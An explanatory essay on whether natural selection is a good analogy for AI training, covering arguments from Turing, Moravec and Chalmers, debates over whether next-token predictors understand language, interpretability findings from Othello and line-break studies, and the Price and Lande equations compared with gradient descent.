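# Evolution as an analogy for machine learning, and what it shows about intelligence

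## The argument from evolution and the ideas it uses

The argument from evolution is a family of arguments about machine intelligence. All of them start from the fact that natural selection, which has no understanding or foresight, produced human beings who think. Modern AI systems are produced by a different mindless process called training, a long series of small numerical adjustments. Some people cite evolution to show that a mindless process can in principle produce a mind. Others cite it to forecast that machines will soon match human intelligence, and still others to predict what trained machines will want or how they will behave. Some of these uses require a much closer resemblance between evolution and training than others.

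Most people meet the argument in debates over whether chatbots understand anything. In June 2025 the writer Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". He says they write by making statistically informed guesses about the next word. Kelsey Piper quotes him in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) and thinks he is badly wrong. Some researchers share Harper's view. Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, holds that models may appear to understand language without understanding it as humans do.

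The usual reply is a comparison with evolution. Evolution shaped people for survival and reproduction, yet someone doing arithmetic is not thinking about either. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), describes that person as "just doing good, normal, math", and argues that what a program is trained to do likewise need not describe what goes on inside it. He admits that this simple version is "slightly off". In his fuller account, the companies that design AI systems correspond to evolution, and text prediction corresponds to the way a brain learns by predicting its next sensory input. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026) also favour the comparison, but in *The Darwinian Mind of the Machine* they call the training itself a hyper-accelerated evolution.

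### Selection, training and prediction

Natural selection is the change in a population that follows when heritable variants differ in how many offspring they leave. For example, a hundred beetles might live on brown soil, ten of them brown and ninety green, with young that inherit their parents' color. Birds spot the green ones more easily, so a brown beetle leaves three surviving young on average and a green one leaves two. Brown beetles make up 10% of the first generation, 14% of the second, 20% of the third, and about 86% after ten rounds of breeding. Fitness is the expected reproductive success of a variant in a given environment, relative to its rivals. On green grass, the brown beetles would probably be less fit than the green ones.

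Writers often call this process blind or unguided, meaning that nothing in it looks ahead or intends a result. No lineage of beetles turns brown because brown will be useful later. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) notes that evolution produced human intelligence although "it was not aiming at this outcome". Mutation is random in the sense that a change is no more likely to occur because it would help. But "unguided" does not mean "random", because which changes then spread depends systematically on what they do.

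People easily underestimate how much faster selection can be than chance. Suppose a lock opens when twenty switches are all in the right position. Someone who resets all twenty at random will need about a million tries on average. Someone who starts with ten switches wrong and flips one at random each time, undoing any flip that makes things worse, will need about sixty. The second method works only if the person can tell whether each flip helped, and it is disputed whether there was a similar path of gradual improvements from simple nervous systems to human intelligence.

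Gradient descent is the procedure used to train today's AI models. A neural network turns an input into an output through many multiplications and additions, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in those calculations. The loss measures the model's error. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change with each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. For example, a network with a single weight might multiply its input by that weight, and the correct output for the input 2 might be 6. If the weight is 1, the output is 2, which is 4 too low. If the loss is the square of the error, it is 16. A slightly larger weight would lower the loss, so the procedure raises the weight, say to 1.8, where the loss is 5.76, and then to 2.28, where it is about 2.07. The steps shrink as the weight nears 3.

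Each step of gradient descent uses only the local slope of the loss, so the process has no more foresight than natural selection. "Unguided" is a fair description of the individual steps, though not of training as a whole, because people choose the data and the loss with a goal in mind.

Language models are first trained on next-token prediction, the task of guessing the next piece of a text (a token is a word or part of one). STATtr@k (2026), an American Statistical Association site, gives the example "Peanut butter and …", which a trained model continues with "jelly". The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. If that token is "jelly", a probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.3 and a probability of 60% gives a loss of 0.5. Training corrects the model by changing its weights, the same numbers that it uses on every other sentence.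 Cognitive Resonance's *In defense of stochastic parrots* tells a simplified story in which the model records each wrong guess in a "statistical word ledger", though no such separate record exists.

A model with only this training just continues text. For her article in The Argument, Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that had no further training. It continued the sentence with an invented president who had resigned under fire. Companies therefore add later stages of training. Instruction tuning trains the model to carry out requests. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For example, a reply to the question about 1880 that names Rutherford B. Hayes would score higher than one that rambles.

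Piper credits these later stages with almost all the intelligent behaviour that users see. A commenter under her article replied that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution of predictions and that nearly all the information is in the base model. Much of this disagreement is about emphasis, since a chatbot still draws its next token from a set of probabilities after reinforcement learning. The real dispute is whether that fact implies anything about thought.

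### Turing, Moravec and Chalmers

The comparison with evolution is far older than these systems. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wanted a practical way to build a machine that could pass for a person in written conversation. He guessed that it would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. At his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people would need fifty years to write that much, so he looked for a faster method. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind, with very little built in, and then educating it.

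Nobody would find a good child machine at the first attempt, so the experimenter would have to try one after another. Turing compared this process to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection. He hoped that the process would be "more expeditious than evolution", for two reasons. Survival of the fittest is "a slow method for measuring advantages", and an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed it up. The experimenter also does not need to wait for random mutations, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

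Turing's version separates evolution, which corresponds to the search for a good learner, from the learner's education. Part of that education could use rewards and punishments. He described a machine that becomes less likely to repeat whatever came shortly before a punishment and more likely to repeat whatever came before a reward, which is reinforcement learning in outline. He noted that a pupil taught only this way can receive no more information than the number of rewards and punishments, so the teacher needs other channels as well. He acknowledged that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his case as a whole.

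Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford, used the comparison to make a forecast in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). He thought biology and engineering share a constraint. The time needed to find the best assembly of many parts by trial grows exponentially with the number of parts, so anything complicated has to be built in stages, with small assemblies first and larger ones made from them. Because evolution worked under that limit, he concluded that designing the equal of anything that evolved is "not an impossibly difficult task".

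Moravec used flight as his illustration. Birds, bats and insects "clearly demonstrated the possibility" before people managed it, and engineers then surpassed them within a few decades. In his account, the early aviators had lacked enough power for the weight, and he thought computers lacked power in the same way. He estimated that the human visual system applies 10,000 simple operations to a million-pixel image every second, while the PDP-10, the standard research computer of the day, took at least 160 seconds to apply one. That made the machine about 1.6 million times too slow, or 100,000 times after a discount for its greater flexibility. He thought electronics could close the gap in ten years and human equivalence might come by the next decade.

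*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note kept among the papers of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, objected that there was no guarantee the ideas of the time would yield human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the processing power. Moravec kept to his view. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he argued that natural intelligence had evolved in small steps and that artificial intelligence could do the same without great theories.

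The philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and reasons as follows:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution did that, then "we can produce AI (before long)".
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops people from using a capacity they have, such as a disaster, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. The argument for premise 2 is that evolution works without forethought, so people, who have some, should in principle be able to do the same job much faster.

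Chalmers notes that one could resist the argument by holding that evolution needed outside help, a history too complicated to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. To make such doubts explicit, he adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes premise 2 easier to accept, but a reader who thinks evolution needed extraordinary luck must now reject premise 1. Defenders of the argument therefore still have to show that luck played no large part. Shulman and Bostrom emphasize this problem, and they also doubt that what was easy for evolution must be easy for engineers.

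Chalmers claimed only a prima facie case. He said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at more than one half. He stipulated that "intelligence" in the argument means behaviour and dispositions to behave. His argument can therefore succeed without settling whether the resulting machine is conscious or understands anything, which is what Harper and his critics disagree about.

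### Three claims from one fact

With machine search as the method, premise 2 becomes the feasibility claim, that people can produce human-level intelligence by such a search with resources they have or will soon have. Removing the words "before long" from the premise leaves something close to the possibility claim, that a mindless shaping process does not by itself prevent its product from having a mind. Chalmers's premises do not address what the machines would be like, so they do not include the resemblance claim, that trained systems will share particular features of evolved ones, such as goals that differ from what was selected for.

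The possibility claim needs the least support. It answers a general rule, something like "no process that merely improves a score can produce a thinker", which a single counterexample would refute. Human beings are a counterexample if selection counts as a process of that kind, even though evolution took billions of years and genes are unlike weights. This leaves open whether any given language model thinks. A sceptic can also adopt a narrower rule, for instance that no process which only improves the prediction of text can produce a thinker, and human evolution doesn't refute that rule because it wasn't such a process.

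A single success shows that something can happen, but not how many attempts it usually takes. To conclude from evolution's success that engineers will soon succeed too, one has to argue that their problem is no harder than evolution's, or that their tools make up the difference. Time, computing power and luck all matter to this forecast, although the claim that intelligence is possible could ignore them.

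Using evolution to predict what training will produce requires yet another kind of similarity. Two searches can be equally difficult and still produce different results, so showing that evolution and training are comparably difficult does not support the claim that their products will be alike. For that claim to hold, whatever caused the feature in animals must also be at work in training.

### Judging an analogy, with birds and aeroplanes as the test

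The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an analogical argument as one that cites accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that they share a further one. Such conclusions are usually supported only to some degree. Kenny Easwaran, reviewing Paul Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, adds that people resort to analogy mostly in areas they don't yet understand well enough for stronger arguments. Machine intelligence is such an area. There may also be no general rule for telling good analogies from bad. According to Bartha, the philosopher of science John Norton holds that no formal rule can do this, even within a single field.

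If Norton is right, how well an analogy supports its conclusion depends on whether the similarities are relevant to that conclusion, rather than on how many there are. One relevant similarity may be enough. Flight is a good test because the outcome is known.

Birds proved that things heavier than air could fly.

Flying animals were an unreliable guide to when machines would fly. In October 1903, after Samuel Langley's flying machine had failed, a New York Times editorial used evolution to judge the prospects of aviation. IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly for a Million Years* reprints its argument that if a bird with rudimentary wings needed, say, a thousand years to fly easily, and one with no wings ten thousand, then a working flying machine must be a very long way off. The first flight came 69 days later. Moravec began from the same animals and reached the opposite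 conclusion. The editorial was wrong to measure the engineers' task by evolution's time, because engineers can revise a failed design without waiting for generations of reproduction and selection.

A better forecast would have looked at what was still missing, as the Wright brothers did. A passage quoted in *The Wright Brothers* says that people already knew how to build good enough wings and light enough engines, and that balance and steering were the one serious problem left. This counts somewhat against Moravec, who thought power mattered most. But his view also has some support. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, one character forecasts flight from the date at which engines match bird muscle in power for their weight. Another objects that evolution needed billions of generations to produce birds, but the essay's data on engines support the forecaster. The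 two accounts are broadly compatible, since power had to come first and the control problem was solved quickly once it was available. For intelligence, it is an open question whether the problems that remain once there is enough computing power will be as tractable as steering was, and the comparison with birds can't settle it. AI Impacts (2020) compares the measured performance of evolved and engineered flyers to inform expectations about AI, but this too is more about how good the finished products are than about how hard they were to find.

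Birds and aeroplanes resemble each other in the features that have the same cause. Both have wings because both have to get lift from the same air. But a bird must also flap, and according to Live Science's *The Flaws of Human Flight*, vultures do not look like gliders because the effort of flapping affects the shape of their wings. James Usherwood, the researcher behind that finding, concluded that engineers should be cautious about copying nature. Someone in 1900 who used birds to predict the design of flying machines would have been right to expect wings but wrong to expect feathers.

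In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, a pessimist offers the evolution of human intelligence as empirical evidence that current methods of controlling AI will fail. His opponent objects that she expected evidence about AI and got an analogy to an unrelated field. Her complaint is fair until he names a cause that operates in both evolution and AI training. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes that dogs adapted to the surroundings breeders actually gave them, and that AI systems similarly learn behaviour that suits their actual training scenarios. If so, a forecast of what a system will want should start from the details of its training, for which the history of human evolution is a poor substitute.

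## Whether a mindless training process rules out a mind

"Spicy autocomplete" and "word guessing program" are two of the names for chatbots that Piper collects in The Argument. People who use them usually want to draw a conclusion about thought. They seldom write out the reasoning, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Training rewarded the system only for predicting text.
2. A system does only what the process that shaped it rewarded.
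3. Predicting text is not thinking or understanding.
4. So the system does not think or understand.

A person can accept that a language model predicts the next token without concluding that it has no mind. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan, whom Grzankowski, Downes and Forber quote in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), calls next-token prediction "an engineering fact" about these models. He also says that such prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems that are new to the model.

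Evolution is a counterexample to the premise that a system does only what its shaping process rewarded, since people were shaped for reproduction but also do arithmetic. A sceptic could argue instead for a weaker rule, that a system has only the abilities that helped it score well. This rule also fails for people, who can read even though writing is far too recent for selection to have built an ability for it. Even if the rule were roughly right, it wouldn't show that language models don't think, because thinking might be one of the abilities that help in predicting text.

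*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by the AI-risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that predicting text can require reasoning. Its example is an online transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a question and the professor thinks in silence before answering. To predict a novel answer, a model would have to work out how the professor understood the question and how he would apply what he knows. A model that can do this reliably can reason about physics. I see no flaw in that inference, but it leaves open how far training gets, since a model can lower its loss a great deal by learning grammar and stock phrases before learning physics helps.

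Next-token training is also less short-sighted than the word "next" suggests. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves, for one type of network, that minimising the next-token loss yields a model whose longer passages are statistically indistinguishable from the training text. The proof builds on Andrew Yao's 1982 theorem that any test that can tell a sequence of bits from a random one can be used to predict some bit from the ones before it with better-than-chance accuracy. The result concerns the model's output and leaves open what kind of process inside the network produces it.

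### Scott Alexander's levels

In a February 2026 essay in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander replies to commenters on Piper's article who still regard a fine-tuned model as basically a next-token predictor. He argues that they confuse levels. Wherever it is right to call an AI a next-token predictor, he says, it is also right to call a person a predictor of the next sense-datum, meaning the next piece of input from the eyes, ears or skin.

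Alexander's account of people starts with evolution, which optimised the human genome for survival and reproduction. The genome could not include the vocabulary of someone's native language or their mother's face, and it is too small to hold much else that a person needs to know. So evolution produced ways of learning. He thinks the most powerful of these is predictive coding, in which the brain constantly guesses its next sensory input and adjusts the connections between neurons in whatever direction would have improved the guess. Good guesses require knowledge. Someone facing a tiger will predict the next few seconds better if their brain already knows that tigers pounce. A child learns addition partly because it is the only way to predict the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". But an adult who later does a sum carries the one and remembers the order of operations, with no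 sense of predicting anything.

AI companies could not write everything in by hand either, so they relied on learning algorithms, mainly next-token prediction. Alexander ridicules the idea that the resulting model answers a maths question based on how often the fragment "ree", from "three", appears near "ix", from "six". Training kept changes that improved the model's predictions, and a mechanism that does the sum would improve them.

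Alexander cautions that the simple comparison between reproduction and text prediction mixes two loops. Reproduction belongs to the outer loop, evolution, and its counterpart in AI is the companies' profit. Text prediction belongs to the inner loop, learning. He still uses the simple version for teaching because he suspects that most people who talk about stochastic parrots haven't yet learned that humans predict sense-data.

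The sceptic's premise covers every process that shapes a system, so one mismatch between what a process rewards and what the system does refutes it, whichever loop the mismatch comes from. Alexander also argues for a stronger conclusion, that nothing at any level supports the contrast between humans who really think and AIs that merely predict. His argument for this requires predictive coding to be a good theory of how brains learn, and to be what he calls a "very close (not exact)" analogue of token prediction. A reader who doubts these claims about neuroscience can still accept the refutation of the sceptic's premise. Which part of machine learning best corresponds to evolution is a separate question.

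Some people object to the comparison on moral grounds. In her lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender lists ways in which AI research and sales dehumanise people, and puts the "computational metaphor" first. Someone could share her worry about how we speak of people and still agree that the sceptic's inference fails.

### Genes, tokens and competence

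Grzankowski and colleagues, who are philosophers, reach a similar conclusion without relying on a theory of the brain. They ask where someone who reduces a chatbot to its mechanism should stop. If the model is "really" only predicting tokens, one could equally say that it is really only doing linear algebra, not processing words at all. Hardly anyone goes that far, because engineers adjusted the model's numbers to get good predictions. So what a thing does depends partly on what its developers optimised it for, and this can change.

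Play-Doh, for example, began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but the philosophers say it is still just a water displacer, since there is little evidence that the company ever reworked it for lubrication. They think chatbots are like Play-Doh, because after the first stage of training, companies optimise them to answer questions, give advice and be agreeable.

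This is a good argument against the premise that training rewarded the system only for predicting text. It doesn't apply to a model that has had only the first stage of training. It also doesn't show that the system understands anything, since a printed guidebook has the function of giving advice and understands nothing.

Their other argument is that token prediction alone cannot explain what a model is good at. Suppose one model is good at questions about baseball and another is good at baking advice. Both predict tokens, so that can't be why the baseball model is bad at telling someone how to whisk an egg. The philosophers compare reducing a model to token prediction with the gene's-eye view in biology, which holds that selection acts only on genes. Critics of that view point to selfish genetic elements, stretches of DNA that spread by making extra copies of themselves and often disrupt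 the rest of the genome. To explain these cases, biologists need to consider selection on the whole genome as well as on the single element. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, the units that get copied, from interactors, the units whose interactions with the world determine which replicators succeed. In this comparison, tokens are like replicators, and the sentences and paragraphs they form are like interactors. A model does assemble an answer token by token, but that doesn't explain why the answer is sensible.

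A sceptic could reply that token prediction and the training data explain the difference, since the baking model trained on recipes and the baseball model on match reports. I think the sceptic would then be conceding most of the point, because the data differ in subject, and a model can use that difference only if it has learned structure that spans whole passages.

The philosophers also draw a formal parallel between selection and a simple model of reinforcement learning, in which each success makes the learner more likely to choose the same response again. If we treat the probability of each response as its share of a population, and rewards as fitness, the model describes selection in which the best response spreads. But language models get most of their training by gradient descent on text, so the parallel fits them less well.

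In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Daniel Dennett described what Darwin discovered as "competence without comprehension", the ability to do something well without grasping what one is doing or why. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest and so gets all the food, but it doesn't know why it does this. Turing showed the same thing for arithmetic, since a computer can add perfectly without knowing what addition is. Dennett thought that comprehension comes in degrees and consists of many competences working together.

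Both sides can use the phrase. A sceptic can say that a chatbot, though much more elaborate than a cuckoo, also acts without understanding. A defender can answer that none of the neurons in Dennett's own head understood anything, yet he understood Darwin. If Dennett was right, understanding can develop from a process that starts without any, but this doesn't tell us how much of it any particular system has developed.

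### Whether text alone can teach meaning

The sceptic still has the narrower rule, that merely improving the prediction of text cannot produce understanding. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, give a reason to believe it. ("NLU" is short for natural language understanding.)

They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to evoke. Understanding is the process of getting from e to i. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns a window in a world that speaker and listener share. A text corpus contains many instances of e but none of i, so they conclude that a system trained only on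 text cannot learn the relation, however much text it gets.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can pass for B by replying "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to answer similar messages that way. But when a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus cannot help because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick. Bender and Koller tried a version of A's plea on GPT-2, which generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

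Another of their examples is a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without any examples of a program running. They argue that it could not execute a program, because the code by itself doesn't include what the code does. They also cite evidence that infants learning English picked up the sound distinctions of Mandarin from brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio.

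The comparison with evolution is weaker because natural selection acted on animals in contact with the world. An animal that misjudged a tiger could die, whereas a language model that badly predicts text about tigers only gets a higher loss. Perhaps people understand things because of that contact, in which case evolution's success is not evidence that a process without it can produce understanding.

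One reply is that the argument applies to few of the systems people now use. Bender and Koller limit it to systems trained only on form. They accept that adding photographs, or tests that pair a program's inputs with its outputs, could teach some meaning. Companies now also train models on people's judgments of their answers, and many models take images and operate software. When Piper's modified video game crashed, Claude found the latest screenshot on her desktop, read the error message and fixed the fault. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) makes a related point about models that use tools in a loop, where the result of each action is added to the text from which the model predicts next. One such system, GeneGPT, scored 0.83 on a genomics test on which models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Tool use connects a model's outputs to facts outside it, though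 looking something up in a database is limited contact with the world.

Defenders can also say that text contains more information about the world than the octopus story suggests, because people who perceive the world wrote it. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that language models learn the compressed picture of the world that people reason with, rather than the physical world itself. Bender and Koller partly agree, saying that whatever the octopus learned is a reflection of A's and B's intents and of the meaning relation. The dispute is about whether a sufficiently detailed reflection counts as understanding. Grzankowski and colleagues leave the question open, but suspect the answer depends on whether a theory of meaning can be built from the contexts in which words occur.

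Performance probably can't settle whether a model understands language. Bender and Koller wrote that accurate translation by models trained only on separate texts in each language would seem to contradict their thesis, but added that their argument might instead imply that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Because they could say the same about any language task, no success at one can refute them, so researchers have also studied what happens inside the models.

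### What researchers have found inside models

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made a testable version of the sceptic's claim. In a 2023 paper that The New Atlantis quotes in *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, he wrote that language models cannot understand "due to their lack of generative world models". A world model is roughly an internal state that tracks the situation behind the data. If training on sequences never produced one, the sceptic would have good evidence.

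The classic test used Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from about 140,000 real games and millions of artificial ones, without showing it a board or the rules. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports that, at its best, the network made legal moves 99.99% of the time. When the researchers retrained it with a quarter of the possible lines of play missing, 99.98% of its moves in ordinary games were still legal, which makes it implausible that it had simply memorised sequences.

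Li and colleagues then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. They trained 64 probes, small classifiers that each predict the state of one square from the network's internal numbers. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) gives the error rates as 26.2% for an untrained network and 1.7% for the trained one. Simpler linear probes did little better than chance at predicting whether a disc was black or white. When Neel Nanda and colleagues used them to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, the error fell below 10%.

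A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the network used its internal record of a square, researchers changed that record, and the network's later moves changed to match. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), which extends this research to poker, describes similar results for chess, where editing the features for particular pieces predictably shifted the probabilities of moves.

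Yuan and Søgaard repeated the Othello work with seven language models. After training on the full set of artificial games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the models failed in 3% to 6% of cases, or 22% to 37% if they had trained on the smaller set of real games. The board features in different models also aligned closely, with up to 99% accuracy. Yuan and Søgaard call this a counterexample to Bender and Koller.

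I think the Othello network is a counterexample to part of what Bender and Koller said. It is in much the same position as the model that sees Java code but never sees it run, and it recovered the hidden state of the board because that state determines which moves can come next. Form can therefore contain information about something the learner never observes. But the moves in Othello determine the whole board, while ordinary text determines much less about its subject. An accurate internal board also doesn't involve anyone's communicative intent, which is what Bender and Koller mean by meaning.

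In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, on a task that is itself next-token prediction. Much text on the internet has lines of fixed width, and a model that continues it has to predict when a line will break. If lines hold 50 characters and the current one has 42, an eight-letter word won't fit, because it also needs a space before it. A person can see this on the page, but the model receives only a list of numbers standing for tokens, and the width appears nowhere in the text.

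The researchers took ordinary prose, removed the line breaks and put new ones in at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability. The researchers traced the computation and found that the model adds up the lengths of the tokens to count the characters so far, and estimates the line width from earlier lines. It compares the two to get the space remaining and checks whether the next word will fit.

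The character count lies along a twisted curve in the network's internal activity, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variation. The paper explains the curve as a compromise between a single dimension, which could not keep neighbouring counts apart, and a separate dimension for each of 150 counts, which would be wasteful. To compare the count with the width, parts of the network called attention heads rotate the curve for one against the curve for the other, so that the heads give a strong signal when only a certain number of characters remain.

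Two experiments support this account. When the researchers erased the part of the activity that holds the count, predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also replaced the model's count for a 42-character line with the counts for lines of other lengths, which was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A follow-up on openly available models, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how good it is at the task.

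Alexander uses the study to show that a model trained to predict tokens need not work internally like a table of word frequencies, and for this task he is right. The study also counts against the 2021 paper that coined "stochastic parrot". *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* quotes that paper as describing a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", but the line-break mechanism is not haphazard. Still, keeping track of position on a line doesn't require thought, since a typewriter that rings a bell near the margin does it too. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that they got such a clear picture partly because the model is so good at the task, so the mechanisms behind other abilities may be messier.

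### Intelligence, understanding and consciousness

People on both sides often conflate intelligence, understanding and consciousness. Chalmers defined intelligence, for the purposes of his argument, as what a system does or is disposed to do. Understanding is harder to define. Bender and Koller say it requires a link from words to intents, while Marcus says it requires an internal model of the world. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, for instance if it feels pain or sees red.

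A system could perform as if it understood without understanding anything. In his 1980 Chinese Room thought experiment, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following rules in books. His answers look like those of someone who understands the language. Searle granted the performance for the sake of argument but denied that the man understood Chinese. Bender and Koller doubt the performance too, and expect a system trained only on text to fail a sensitive enough test.

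Some philosophers and neuroscientists think consciousness depends on living tissue, perhaps on the way cells keep themselves alive. They can accept everything in this section about intelligence, because a computer might do what an intelligent person does without feeling anything, just as an artificial pump can move blood as a heart does without being alive. Evolution doesn't contradict their view, since every conscious creature we know it to have produced is made of living cells. They could be wrong, but we would need a different argument to show it, because the evolutionary argument is about the kind of process that shaped a mind, not what the mind is made of.

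In The Argument, Piper makes a related complaint about sceptics who define "intelligent" to mean "conscious" and are sure that AIs are not conscious. She asks why they talk about token prediction at all if that is their real objection. I think she is right. Whether a chatbot is conscious is a serious question, and the fact that its training began with guessing words does little to answer it.

Evolution also doesn't show that chatbots do think. A commenter on Alexander's essay in Astral Codex Ten noted that the essay does not argue that they do, and only removes "it's just a next-token predictor" as a reason for denying it. Natural selection produced humans, but it also produced oak trees and bacteria, so something shaped by a mindless process may or may not have a mind, and we have to examine the thing itself to decide.

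## Mutation with selection compared with gradient descent

In the beetle example, one cycle of natural selection is one generation, and a beetle's only score is the number of young it leaves. If a beetle has good camouflage and a weak immune system, that number reflects both traits, and the beetle's death leaves no record of what was wrong with it. The next generation starts with its parents' genes, plus new mutations.

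Each step of gradient descent usually starts with a single network and a small random batch of examples; this version is called stochastic gradient descent. The backpropagation algorithm works backwards through the network's calculations to find the slope of the loss for every weight, so a network with a million weights gets a million slopes at each step.

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
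|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Genes differ among individuals alive at the same time | There is one network, and the batch of examples changes from step to step |
| Measurement | Individuals leave more or fewer young | The program computes the loss and its slope for every weight |
| What survives | Genes of the individuals that breed | One adjusted set of weights |
| Input to the next step | A population with its remaining variation, plus new mutations | The new weights and, in some methods, a running average of earlier slopes |

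The two cycles look quite different, but the average effect of one generation can have nearly the same formula as one step of training.

### The Price and Lande equations

The Price equation gives the change in the average of any trait over one generation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, z̄ is the population average, and Δz̄ is the change in that average. The relative fitness w is the individual's number of offspring divided by the average number. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. In the last term, Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring, and E is the average over the population. That term covers anything that changes the trait as it is passed on, such as mutations that tend to shrink it.

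For the beetles, let z be 1 for brown and 0 for green, so z̄ starts at 0.1. Brown beetles leave three young and green ones leave two, for an average of 2.1. Dividing by that average gives a w of 1.43 for brown and 0.95 for green. The covariance is the average of w times z, minus the product of their averages, which is 0.143 − 0.1 = 0.043. The young inherit colour exactly, so the last term is zero and the brown share rises from 10% to 14.3%.

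In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025), the biologist Steven Frank calls the Price equation a notational description of change that assumes nothing about how traits change. The equation is true by definition, and it can't predict anything until someone supplies the fitness values.

The Lande equation does make assumptions, and its form is close to that of gradient descent:

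Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄

Now z̄ is a list of several average traits, and W̄ is the population's mean fitness. The fitness gradient, ∇ ln W̄, lists how much the logarithm of mean fitness would rise for a small increase in each average trait. G is a table of heritable variances and covariances. Its diagonal entries give the inherited variation in each trait, and the other entries give how strongly individuals inherit two traits together.

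In *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, Vanchurin (2026) derives one equation from the other. He assumes that offspring resemble their parents on average, which removes the last term of the Price equation. He then treats fitness as linear near the population average, so that an individual's fitness is a constant plus the slope times its distance from the average. The constant has no covariance with the traits and drops out, which leaves the covariance of the traits multiplied by the slope. The linear approximation is good only if individuals don't differ much.

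Suppose the birds on an island have a heritable variance in body mass of 4 g², and each extra gram raises fitness by 5%. Average mass then rises by 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 g in a generation. If mass and wing length have a heritable covariance of 3 g·mm, average wing length also rises by 0.15 mm, even if wing length itself has no effect on fitness. If the birds had no heritable variation in mass, their average mass would stay the same, however useful a heavier body might be.

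Plain gradient descent changes the weights by −η ∇L, where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, is a number the engineer chooses. In the Lande equation, G takes the place of η. It can be large for one trait and zero for another, and it depends on the population's history.

### Why random mutations climb a slope

Selection among random mutations follows the fitness gradient on average, even though mutations have no preferred direction and hardly any single one points straight uphill. Suppose a parent produces one exact copy of itself and one mutant, and the fitter of the two is more likely to survive. If the mutation is tiny, the change in fitness depends only on how far it moves uphill. For every mutation that goes uphill and to the left, an equally likely one goes uphill and to the right with the same chance of survival, so their sideways parts cancel in the average. Uphill mutants survive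 more often than downhill ones, so the average surviving mutation points straight up the slope.

This argument requires a fixed fitness function, no sexual reproduction, and tiny mutations that are equally likely in every direction.

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) proves a precise link between mutation with selection and gradient descent for neural networks. The procedure adds an independent random number to every weight, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. It keeps the change if the loss falls or stays the same. If the loss rises by ΔU, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU), where a larger β means stricter selection. In the limit of small σ, the average path of the weights follows gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2.

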